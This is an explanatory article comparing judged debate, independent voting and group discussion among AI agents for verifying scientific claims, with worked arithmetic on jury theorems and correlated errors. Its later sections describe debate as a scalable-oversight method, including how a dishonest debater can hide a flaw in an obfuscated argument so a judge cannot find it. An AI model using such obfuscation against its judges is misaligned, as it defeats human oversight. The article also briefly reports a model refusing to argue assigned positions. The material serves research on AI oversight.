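# Debate or independent voting: two ways for AI agents to judge scientific claims

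## The task and the two procedures, step by step

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a body of evidence supports a statement. Journalists do it for political speeches, and medical researchers do it, with far more work, when they review the literature on a treatment. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now check a scientific claim against a passage of research text and give a verdict within seconds. Because a single model's answer may be wrong, developers often combine several AI agents, which are language models each with its own instructions and role.

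In a *judged debate*, a supporter and a skeptic argue opposite sides of the claim and a separate judge gives the verdict. In an *independent vote*, several evaluators reach verdicts without seeing one another's work, and a fixed rule, usually the majority, combines them. Judged debate grew out of research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, while voting is a much older idea. Many papers also use "debate" for a *group discussion*, in which evaluators read one another's answers, may revise their own, and then vote or seek consensus.

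### Claim, evidence and verdict

The task is to read a claim and some evidence and give one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough evidence. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a widely used set of such problems with 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts, mostly biomedical. Annotators wrote the claims by rephrasing sentences in which one paper cites another, without looking at the cited abstract. Each claim had to state a single finding that could be checked against one source. Papers usually cite work that supports them, so an expert negated some of the claims to obtain refuted ones. Other annotators then read each claim beside the cited abstract, chose a label and marked the sentences that justified it. They labelled 556 claims as supported, 337 as refuted and 516 as having too little information. When annotators labelled 232 of the claim-abstract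 pairs a second time, agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so any score on SciFact is affected by some human disagreement.

Each label applies to a claim paired with an abstract. Wadden and colleagues chose to label pairs because deciding whether a scientific claim is true would take a systematic review by a team of experts. Two abstracts can also give conflicting evidence on the same claim. Their system found one abstract that supported and one that refuted the claim that the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir had helped coronavirus patients. *SciFact-Open* (2022), a later extension to a larger body of abstracts, defines the labels in the same way.

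Suppose the claim is that a certain drug lowers mortality in adults with high blood pressure, and the only evidence is an abstract. In the study it describes, 60 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks, and systolic blood pressure fell by 9 mmHg more in the drug group. The abstract doesn't mention deaths, so the right verdict is "not enough evidence", even though the claim may well be true. A cardiologist asked whether the claim is true could draw on decades of trials that link lower blood pressure to fewer deaths, and might fairly answer "probably". But the task is to judge whether this evidence supports the claim, so the cardiologist would have to set those trials aside.

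The line between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" also needs care. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, instructs evaluators to answer "refuted" only when the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim. Without that rule, a naive judge treats a claim as contradicted when the evidence just doesn't mention it. *SciClaims* (2025), a system for biomedical claims, has a similar rule. By contrast, *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) lets an agent answer "refute" when a thorough search finds nothing in the claim's favour. That is defensible for an agent that searches a whole literature, but under the same rule an agent with only one abstract would judge the drug claim refuted.

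Some researchers avoid the problem by reducing SciFact to two labels, but they do so in different ways. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) drops every claim without evidence (284 of the 809 training claims), along with 77 that draw on several documents. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) keeps claims without evidence and merges them with the refuted ones under the label "not grounded". The first test would exclude the drug claim and the second would count it as "not grounded", so their accuracy figures are not comparable.

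### How prior knowledge gets in

A language model has absorbed the cardiologist's background knowledge from its training text, and telling it to ignore that knowledge does not reliably work. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested this by deleting the sentences a model had cited for its verdict and asking again, repeating this for four rounds. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough evidence". On SciFact, after the first deletion, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 52% of its original accuracy, GPT-4o-mini 37% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 24%. Some of this retained accuracy is legitimate, since an abstract may contain a second sentence that supports the claim, and after four deletions every off-the-shelf model had lost more than 90% of its accuracy. A version of Llama fine-tuned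 in the usual way, only on claims that came with their evidence, still kept about 85%. Its training had not taught it to withhold a verdict. These models are small and well behind those of late 2026, but the training problem does not depend on size.

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, asked models for a verdict before showing them any evidence. On claims from fact-checking sites and similar sources, GPT-4o-mini switched to the right answer in only 25% of the cases where it had been consistently wrong and then received accurate evidence, and DeepSeek-v3 did so in 41%. Sun and colleagues also supplied doctored evidence, and scored a model as reliable when it kept its correct first verdict. This is the right way to score if the task is to judge whether the claim is true, but keeping the first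 verdict is an error if the task is to judge whether the supplied evidence supports the claim.

The wording of the claims may also give away some verdicts. Wadden and colleagues found that a model did poorly when it saw only SciFact's claims, without the abstracts, and concluded that the negated claims had introduced no severe giveaways. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) repeated the test and reported scores well above guessing. Some correct verdicts on SciFact may therefore depend little on the evidence, whichever procedure produced them.

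### Judged debate

In the drug example, the supporter and the skeptic each receive the claim and the abstract. The supporter must argue that the abstract supports the claim, and the skeptic must argue that it does not. In the first round, the supporter writes that the drug beat a placebo by 9 mmHg in a controlled comparison, and that high blood pressure kills. The skeptic writes that the abstract has no figures on deaths, and that a trial of 60 patients over twelve weeks would produce too few deaths to compare. Each then reads what the other wrote and replies. The supporter argues that doctors accept blood pressure as a stand-in for mortality, and the skeptic answers that nothing in the abstract establishes that link for this drug. After a third round, the judge reads the transcript and returns a verdict, which should be "not enough evidence" if the debate has gone well.

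*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this sequence for questions about short stories. The debates ran for three rounds, each argument was limited to 150 words, and the debaters had a scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge could read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) followed this procedure closely across a wider range of subjects. Both papers gave the debaters two answers, exactly one of them correct. Claim verification has three verdicts but only two debaters, so the skeptic has to cover both "refuted" and "not enough evidence", and the judge has to decide between those two without a debater arguing for one over the other.

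Assigning sides is meant to ensure that the judge hears arguments both for and against the claim. It also requires one agent to argue for a wrong position, and language models do not always comply. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to write documents supporting various claims and found that it sometimes refused when it judged the claim false. Their task had no opposing agent, but a similar refusal by the supporter in a debate would make the debate one-sided.

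Other designs relax the assignment of sides. In Kenton and colleagues' *open debate*, one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) replaces the opponent with a *critic*, which says whether it agrees with a proposed answer and why. The usual baseline for all of these designs is *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues one side to the judge unopposed.

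Debaters can speak simultaneously, each seeing only earlier rounds, or take turns, which lets the second speaker answer the first within the same round but gives one debater the last word. Speaking simultaneously removes that advantage, but one argument still appears above the other in the transcript, and a judge may favour an argument because of where it appears. Khan and colleagues therefore had each debate judged twice, with the order swapped.

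The judge's access to the evidence varies more than any other part of the design. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges saw the arguments but none of the scientific sources behind them. Khan and colleagues' judges could not read the story either, but a software tool marked quotations that matched its text exactly. Elasky and colleagues' judges saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. This choice could decide the verdict on the drug claim. The skeptic's best point is that the abstract has no mortality data, which no quotation can prove. A judge without the abstract would have to take the skeptic's word for it, while the supporter could point to a verified quotation about blood pressure.

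### Independent vote

Five evaluators now receive the same drug claim and abstract, each in a separate context, so none has access to the others' answers. Each returns a verdict, a short reason and perhaps a confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose three answer "not enough evidence" because the abstract has no data on deaths, and two answer "supported" because lower blood pressure prevents deaths.

A majority rule gives the verdict "not enough evidence", while a unanimity rule gives no verdict. A confidence-weighted rule adds up the confidence behind each answer. If the three evaluators who answered "not enough evidence" report 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, and the two who answered "supported" report 0.95 and 0.9, then "supported" wins by 1.85 to 1.7. Weighting helps only if confident evaluators are right more often, and here the confident pair relied on outside knowledge. Evaluators can state their confidence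 themselves, or it can be taken from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025), a software library for building AI judges, supports the use of such probabilities and includes ready-made designs for judged debate and a voting "jury".

With three possible verdicts, five evaluators can split two, two and one. The designer has to decide beforehand whether to handle a tie by adding another evaluator, returning a default verdict or abstaining. A verdict of "not enough evidence" is a finding about the abstract, whereas a panel that abstains makes no finding. Ji's three-agent panel takes any verdict that two agents share. If no two agree, the panel rejects the claim if the agent in the skeptic's role rejected it, and otherwise abstains.

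The evaluators may be different models or copies of one model, whose answers differ because models choose their words partly at random. Separate contexts stop evaluators from influencing one another, but evaluators with the same training can still make the same mistakes. For example, if a model equates lower blood pressure with fewer deaths, five copies of it can all make that mistake independently. *Error correlation* measures how much two evaluators tend to be wrong on the same claims, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

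### Group discussion

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formally relates voting to discussion. In an independent vote, each agent *i* of *N* gives a first answer *y*<sub>*i*,0</sub>, and a voting rule *V* returns the result *V*(*y*<sub>1,0</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*N*,0</sub>). In a group discussion, each agent then reads other agents' answers and writes a new one, for *T* rounds, and the same rule applied to the last answers returns *V*(*y*<sub>1,*T*</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*N*,*T*</sub>). An independent vote is the case *T* = 0. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the prompts for a discussion round give each agent its own previous verdict and those of the others. The agent must then defend its verdict, correct it or explain why another agent is right.

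Many of these studies have "debate" in the title. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 of them in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no widely accepted definition of the term. In one early definition, the agents work towards a common answer. Another does not require consensus, and in a third, a judge manages a "tit for tat" exchange. Of the 151 designs in the review, 38.4% had a judge.

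Role names can be just as misleading. Ji's panel has a skeptic and an advocate, but it is a group discussion because both vote along with a third agent, and a fixed rule produces the result. The word "voting" can also mislead. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared four voting rules with three consensus thresholds (more than half, more than two-thirds, everyone), all applied after the agents had discussed the question. When a vote tied, the agents talked for another round and voted again. One rule let agents approve as many answers as they liked. They approved nearly everything, so 59% of those discussions ended without a decision.

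In a group discussion, the agents who argue also decide, and usually nobody has to keep defending a side once the others disagree. In a judged debate, the advocates keep defending their sides, and an agent that has not already given a verdict decides. Findings about whether discussion improves on a vote, whether positive or negative, therefore don't show whether a judge would learn something from two committed advocates.

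An independent vote can still be collaborative, because the evaluators share the goal of reaching the right verdict and none is instructed to win, even though they do not share drafts. Suppose the two evaluators who accepted the drug claim now read the other three answers and switch. They may have switched because the abstract has no data on deaths, which is the kind of correction discussion is meant to produce, or because they were outnumbered, which is *herding*. The final tally is five to nil in both cases. It looks stronger than three to two, but it may contain no additional information, and it hides the split that would have warned a human reader. A designer can recover part of what is lost by storing every evaluator's first verdict before the discussion starts.

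### Counting model calls

Making more calls to a model often improves accuracy by itself, so a fair comparison has to keep the number of calls roughly equal. A vote among *N* evaluators takes *N* calls, since a simple program can apply the voting rule. A group discussion with *T* rounds of revision takes *N*(*T* + 1) calls. A judged debate with *R* rounds takes 2*R* calls for the debaters and at least one for the judge.

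| Procedure | Setting | Calls per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single evaluator | One verdict | 1 |
| Independent vote | Five evaluators | 5 |
| Group discussion | Three agents, one revision (Ji) | 6 |
| Group discussion | Five agents, two revisions (Choi and colleagues) | 15 |
| Judged debate | Opening statements only, one judgment | 3 |
| Judged debate | Three rounds, one judgment | 7 |
| Judged debate | Three rounds, judged again with the order swapped | 8 |
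| Judged debate | Three rounds, best of four drafts for each argument (Kenton and colleagues) | 31 |

The extras in the last row add up quickly. In their main experiments, Kenton and colleagues generated four drafts of each argument and used another call to pick the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues' strongest debaters chose from sixteen drafts of each argument, or 96 drafts per debate, not counting the calls for scoring and judging.

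A plain seven-call debate is therefore best compared with a vote among seven evaluators, since a single evaluator is too weak a baseline. Calls are only a rough measure of computation, because a debater in the third round reads more text than an evaluator who sees the claim and one abstract. Tokens, the word fragments providers charge for, are a more exact measure. Waiting time also differs, because seven evaluators can work at once, while a three-round debate needs at least four steps in sequence.

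### Measuring the verdicts

The verdicts below are invented. Two evaluators judge the same 20 claims, of which the evidence supports 14.

| Right verdict | Claims | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 14 | 14 supported | 10 supported, 4 not enough evidence |
| Refuted | 2 | 2 supported | 2 refuted |
| Not enough evidence | 4 | 4 supported | 2 not enough evidence, 2 supported |

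Evaluator A accepts everything. Both evaluators are nonetheless right 14 times out of 20.

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 70% | 70% |
| False acceptance | Share of unsupported claims that the evaluator accepts | 100% | 33% |
| False rejection | Share of supported claims that the evaluator fails to accept | 0% | 29% |
| False discovery rate | Share of accepted claims that are in fact unsupported | 30% | 17% |
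| Macro-F1 | Average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts | 0.27 | 0.72 |

"Unsupported" here covers both refuted claims and those with not enough evidence. The F1 score for a verdict is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* counts the claims that correctly received the verdict, *FP* those that received it wrongly and *FN* those that should have received it but didn't. Evaluator A scores 0.82 on "supported" and zero on the other two. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores with equal weight for each verdict, however rare, so those zeros pull the average down. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1, with two verdicts instead of three, because accuracy would have rewarded judges that defaulted to one answer.

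Which error matters more depends on how the verdicts will be used. A researcher screening thousands of claims for follow-up may tolerate false acceptances, while someone compiling treatment advice cannot. Abstentions also need a stated scoring rule. Ji counts each one as an error, which penalises a panel as heavily for abstaining as for answering wrongly.

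## What theory says voting and debate can deliver

In theory, several mediocre evaluators can be more accurate by voting together than any of them is alone, and debate could help a judge reach correct verdicts on questions too large to check unaided. Language models only partly meet the assumptions behind these mathematical results, and simple arithmetic shows how much this weakens the results.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

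The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result about voting in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. The majority does worse than a single voter if *p* is below one half, and its accuracy then falls towards zero as voters are added.

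If three evaluators each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether an abstract supports a claim, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

| Independent evaluators | Majority accuracy if each is right 70% of the time | Majority accuracy if each is right 40% of the time |
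|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 24.7% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 17.4% |

Claim verification has three verdicts, so the most common verdict can win without a majority. Under that rule, a large independent panel will usually be right if each evaluator is more likely to choose the right verdict than either of the others, even if the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%. But this condition must hold for each claim separately. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of wrongly accepting the drug claim from the previous section. A majority of 21 copies voting independently would accept it about 83% of the time, so the panel would be wrong more often than a single copy.

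### When evaluators share their mistakes

Evaluators can average 70% accuracy and still usually be wrong about many claims. Suppose each evaluator is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the claims, but only 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, where they share a misconception. Their average accuracy is 70%. Voting pushes accuracy towards 100% on the first group and towards zero on the second, so a panel of five reaches 74.6% overall and no panel can exceed 75%.

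A simpler way to model shared mistakes is to assume that, with probability *ρ*, all the evaluators copy one common verdict, which is right with probability *p*. Otherwise they vote independently. If *M* is the accuracy of an independent majority, the panel's accuracy is

*ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)*M*.

In this shared-draw model, *ρ* is also the error correlation between any two evaluators. With *p* = 0.7 and *ρ* = 0.6, five evaluators reach an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.837, or about 75.5%. Three independent evaluators would do better. Adding more evaluators can't raise the panel's accuracy above 82%, because 60% of the time the panel amounts to a single evaluator. The gain from voting is always 1 − *ρ* times what it would be with independent errors, so here five evaluators add 5.5 percentage points instead of 13.7.

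The error correlation between pairs does not determine the ceiling, though. In the example with the shared misconception, the correlation is 0.57. The shared-draw model would give a ceiling of 83% for that value, but the true ceiling is 75%. To find out how accurate a panel is, a designer has to test it on claims with known labels.

### How strongly language models' errors correlate

Disagreement within a panel is weak evidence of whether its members' errors are correlated or independent. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three different models discuss questions from six benchmarks and then vote. When the models split, the minority was right about one time in four, which He and colleagues attribute to correlated errors. But independent errors can produce the same figure. If three evaluators choose independently between two answers, each with probability *p* of being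 right, the minority in a split is right with probability 1 − *p*, which is one in four when *p* is 75%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence by comparing many models question by question. It covers 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed modestly more if they shared a developer or a base architecture. On Hugging Face, a shared developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement and a shared architecture with about 8. Choosing evaluators from different companies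 therefore removes only part of the overlap in their errors.

These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. They don't measure how often the models err on the same questions, so they are not values of *ρ*. They still matter for a vote with three possible verdicts, because wrong votes are less likely to win when they are split between the two wrong verdicts than when they are concentrated on one.

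Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to *ρ*. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement exaggerates how similar accurate models are. Goel and colleagues started from a statistic that corrects for this,

*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>),

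where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share that unrelated models of the same accuracy would produce. They then extended it to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each option. For yes-or-no verdicts from equally accurate evaluators, *κ* is the same as *ρ*.

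Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after allowing for developer and architecture. The models in both studies are much weaker than those of late 2026. If the trend has continued, a panel of current models is more accurate to begin with but gains less accuracy from voting than the jury theorem would suggest.

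The errors of copies of one model overlap even more. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered each of 12,032 hard multiple-choice questions 128 times. The researchers grouped these answers into 16 voters of eight answers each. The best single voter was right on 35.8% of the questions and the majority on 40.7%. At least one of the 16 voters was right on only 44.7% of the questions, so no rule for combining their votes could have gained more than four points over the majority. If the voters' errors had been independent, at least one voter would have been right on more than 99% of the questions.

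### Voting thresholds and base rates

A stricter rule than the majority vote used so far accepts fewer unsupported claims but rejects more supported ones. Whether this is better overall depends on the *base rate*, the share of all claims that are supported. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are supported, and three independent evaluators each judge 80% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported claims correctly. *Precision*, the share of accepted claims that are supported, equals one minus the false discovery rate.

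| Rule for accepting a claim | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator accepts it | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 50% | 80.0% |
| At least two of three accept it | 179 of 200 | 83 of 800 | 68% | 89.6% |
| All three accept it | 102 of 200 | 6 of 800 | 94% | 89.6% |

Requiring unanimity raises precision from 68% to 94%, but it rejects about 49% of the supported claims. Accuracy is the same under both rules because they differ only on claims that two evaluators accept and one rejects. At this base rate, about 77 of those claims are supported and about 77 are unsupported, so a claim accepted by two votes to one is equally likely to be either.

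The base rate also makes it risky to apply a benchmark's precision figure to a new source of claims. On SciFact, where 39% of the claims are supported, the same three evaluators would have a precision of about 85% by majority vote. If only a fifth of the hypotheses a system generates hold up, the same evaluators' precision would fall to 68%.

Correlated errors remove most of the benefit of requiring unanimity. With *ρ* = 0.6 in the shared-draw model, precision is 56% by majority and 58% by unanimity, but unanimity still rejects 32% of the supported claims, against 16% for the majority. Requiring three agents to agree is a strong safeguard when they can make different mistakes, but when they mostly make the same ones, it rejects more good claims and still lets most of the bad ones through.

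### Why a lie should lose a debate

The theoretical case for judged debate begins with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper treats debate as a game with one winner, and its central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false account, while the opponent needs to expose only one false part. If this claim holds, both agents do best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

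One of their examples is counting prime numbers, and a small version shows how the debate works. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose a debater says there are 173. The debater must then state how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two numbers must add up to 173, so at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The debater must split that half in the same way. After ten rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore reject the false total after a few additions and one easy test. As the range grows, the number of rounds increases far more slowly than the number of primes.

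Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, generalizes this. Suppose the judge can do only *polynomial* work, meaning work that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the judge can solve the class of problems called P. If one adviser supplies a solution to check, the judge can solve problems in the class NP. Each further round of debate extends the range. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially and both debaters play perfectly, the judge gets correct answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof works because any such problem can be written in the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move …", which is the form of a debate.

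The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies the final test without error. Irving and colleagues add that debaters must not be able to fake the material they reveal, and they call the complexity results "analogies only". Agents are supposed to reach perfect play through training, by debating repeatedly and learning from the judge's decisions. Elasky and Nakasako point out that most experiments with language models skip this training and just instruct existing models to debate.

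Later work reduced how much the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to one step as wrong. The judge reads only the pointer, the step and its two inputs, which comes to 23 bits for a computation of about a million steps. The result still assumes that the debaters are all-powerful and that the judge gets the last check right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats an older warning that debate helps only judges who already have a minimum level of ability.

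For claim verification, the theory suggests how a skeptic could win on a point that no quotation can prove, such as the lack of data on deaths in the drug example. The supporter could disprove that point with a quotation, so if an able supporter who wants to win doesn't offer one, that is evidence that the skeptic is right, even for a judge who can't read the abstract. The theory is less useful when the judge can read everything, as with a 250-word abstract. It is better suited to evidence that is too long to check directly, such as a 300-page trial report or the hundreds of studies behind a review.

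### Obfuscated arguments

The prime-counting debate works because the opponent always knows which half is wrong, but a debater with limited computing power may not. For example, fast tests can show that a 600-digit number is composite without revealing any of its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime and splits the claim into "it has no factor below *X*" and "it has no factor from *X* upwards", leaving out 1 and the number itself. The opponent knows from the test that at least one half is false, but identifying a false half at every split would amount to finding a factor, which is much harder than running the test.

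In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that an honest opponent can't find the flaw, even when both know there is one. Suppose a supporter defends an unsupported claim with an argument of 100 technical steps, exactly one of them false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 90% chance of missing the false one. The skeptic can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest skeptic could say just as easily about an argument with 100 correct steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the problem emerged without prompting in early debate experiments.

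### Repairs to the theory

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which the supporter must write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. The skeptic can check every step and point to a bad one, and the judge then asks a human about that step alone. The honest side needs only polynomial work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, and the result extends to human judgements that vary at random.

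The drawback is the length of the argument. An AI system may reach a conclusion through a short argument that it can check but people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version people can check may be too long for the system to produce. Letting the debaters explore only part of that long version brings back the obfuscation problem.

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, keeps the short route but changes the skeptic's job. The supporter (the *prover*) breaks the claim into subclaims, and the skeptic (the *estimator*) states how probable each one is instead of having to find the flaw. The supporter then picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the 100-step example, a skeptic who knows that one unknown step is false can give every step a probability of 99%. The supporter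 doesn't know which step is false either, so it can't reliably pick a probability that is wrong. The skeptic wins on average, with computing effort comparable to the supporter's.

But a skeptic could also defeat a correct 100-step argument by giving each step a probability of 99%. The protocol therefore accepts only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. A claim that rests on several separate trials can meet this condition, while one that rests on a long chain of inferences may not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after finding an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Without stability, an honest skeptic still defeats false arguments, but a supporter may be unable to win with a true one. The protocol thus risks rejecting true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

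Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that debate needs two equally able agents with the right incentives, one of them truthful, and that developers may not be able to ensure any of this. They replace the second debater with spot checks on a single agent's work. The checks suffice if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it would stand even if a small share of the judgements behind it were wrong. Suppose a literature review rests on 10,000 small judgements and its conclusion would survive errors in up to 5% of them. If more than 5% were wrong, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The full protocol also has to stop the agent from changing its answers once it learns which ones the judge will check. It does not work for fragile conclusions, where a single wrong judgement changes the outcome. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks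 robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, so their alternative to debate includes a form of voting.

### When hearing arguments improves a verdict

None of these theorems predicts how often a particular judge will be right after a particular debate. A simple accounting identity shows what an experiment has to measure. Suppose a judge is right with probability *p* before hearing any arguments. Let *r* be the share of wrong verdicts that the arguments correct, and *b* the share of right verdicts that they overturn. The change in accuracy is

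(1 − *p*)*r* − *pb*.

Debate makes a judge more accurate only if *r*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the judge's accuracy before the debate, *r* is the share of wrong verdicts that the debate corrects, and *b* is the share of right verdicts that it overturns. At *p* = 0.8, *r* must be more than four times *b*, because the judge starts with four right verdicts for every wrong one. If a debate corrects 40% of the wrong verdicts and overturns 10% of the right ones, then out of 100 claims it corrects eight verdicts and overturns eight, so accuracy stays at 80%. With the same two rates, a judge who started at 60% would gain ten percentage points, and one who started at 90% would lose five.

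The identity also applies to voting. If an evaluator and two independent colleagues are each right 70% of the time and decide by majority vote, the colleagues correct 49% of the evaluator's wrong verdicts, when both are right, and overturn 9% of its right ones, when both are wrong. The net gain in accuracy is 0.3 × 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.09, the same 8.4 points as in the jury theorem. For group discussion, Choi and colleagues prove that in a simplified model the two terms cancel on average. For judged debate, there is no formula for *r* and *b*, because they depend on how persuasive each side is and how well the judge can check the arguments.

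A debate that starts from an accurate vote therefore has little to gain. If the vote of five independent evaluators is right 83.7% of the time, a debate that reopens every verdict improves accuracy only if it corrects wrong verdicts at more than five times the rate at which it overturns right ones. Reopening only the split votes is less demanding, because the panel is less accurate on those and the required ratio is therefore smaller.

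### The condition in a study of data cleaning

Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, tested a version of this condition on the correction of errors in data tables. They call their procedure debate, but it has no judge. One agent, the generator, proposes an answer, a critic challenges it, and the generator decides what to change, for up to three rounds. Their *debate benefit condition* is

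(1 − *p*<sub>g</sub>) *p*<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>r</sub> > *p*<sub>g</sub> (1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>),

where *p*<sub>g</sub> is the generator's accuracy, *p*<sub>c</sub> the critic's accuracy in judging the generator's outputs, and *p*<sub>r</sub> the chance that the generator finds the right answer once the critic has correctly flagged an error. It is the inequality above with *r* = *p*<sub>c</sub>*p*<sub>r</sub> and *b* = 1 − *p*<sub>c</sub>.

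When a correction is a simple flip from yes to no, *p*<sub>r</sub> is 1 and the condition is met only if the critic is more accurate than the generator. If the right replacement is harder to find, the critic must be even more accurate. For a generator that is right 80% of the time, the critic's accuracy must exceed 89% when half of the flagged errors get the right replacement, and 95% when a fifth do. Claim verification with three verdicts lies somewhere in between, because an agent that rejects "supported" can still choose wrongly between "refuted" and "not enough evidence".

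The critic helped most where it could look things up. When asked to find faulty cells in 100 tables, Claude 4 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.19 alone and 0.47 with a critic. A majority vote over five of its own answers scored 0.18, because the samples missed the same cells and the vote discarded faults that only one of them had found. On 50 tasks that required filling in missing values, the critic lowered accuracy from 76% to 64%. Claude got 38 of these right alone, and the critic led it to overturn seven of those answers and correct one of the other 12. This makes *b* 18% (7 of 38) and *r* 8% (1 of 12), and *r* would have had to be above 58% for the critic to raise accuracy. With only 50 tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

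Transcripts from a third task, planning a series of cleaning steps, show how the damage happened. The generator agreed with 95% of the critic's objections, but only about half of the steps it added in response addressed real problems in the data. Parmar and colleagues then let the critic run code on the table and told the generator to act only on objections that cited specific data. The share of plan steps that referred to existing columns rose from 0.81 with the generator alone to 0.87. It was 0.74 with a critic that had no tools, and 0.80 when the generator used the same tools to check its own work. Neither the critic nor the tools helped alone, but the combination lowered *b* by making groundless objections easier to ignore.

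Parmar and colleagues report that their condition gave the right direction for every type of task they studied and produced no false positives in 19 comparisons from earlier papers. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because they measured the generator's accuracy but for most tasks rated the critic's only as "high" or "low", depending on whether it could check an answer against the data. For finding faulty cells they did give the critic a number, but they used the precision of the answers after the debate, which already includes the effect they were trying to predict. The condition also uses the same critic accuracy for right and wrong answers. A critic that objects to everything catches every error but also challenges every right answer, so a real test has to measure *r* and *b* separately. Parmar and colleagues leave scientific claims to future work.

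## Benchmark experiments on voting against group discussion

Researchers can measure what a group discussion adds by counting the agents' votes before they read one another's answers and again afterwards. Choi and colleagues did this with five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, and on average the vote before the discussion was more accurate. Some later experiments have found discussion more accurate, but they used different tasks and stopping rules and many more model calls.

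### Votes before and after discussion

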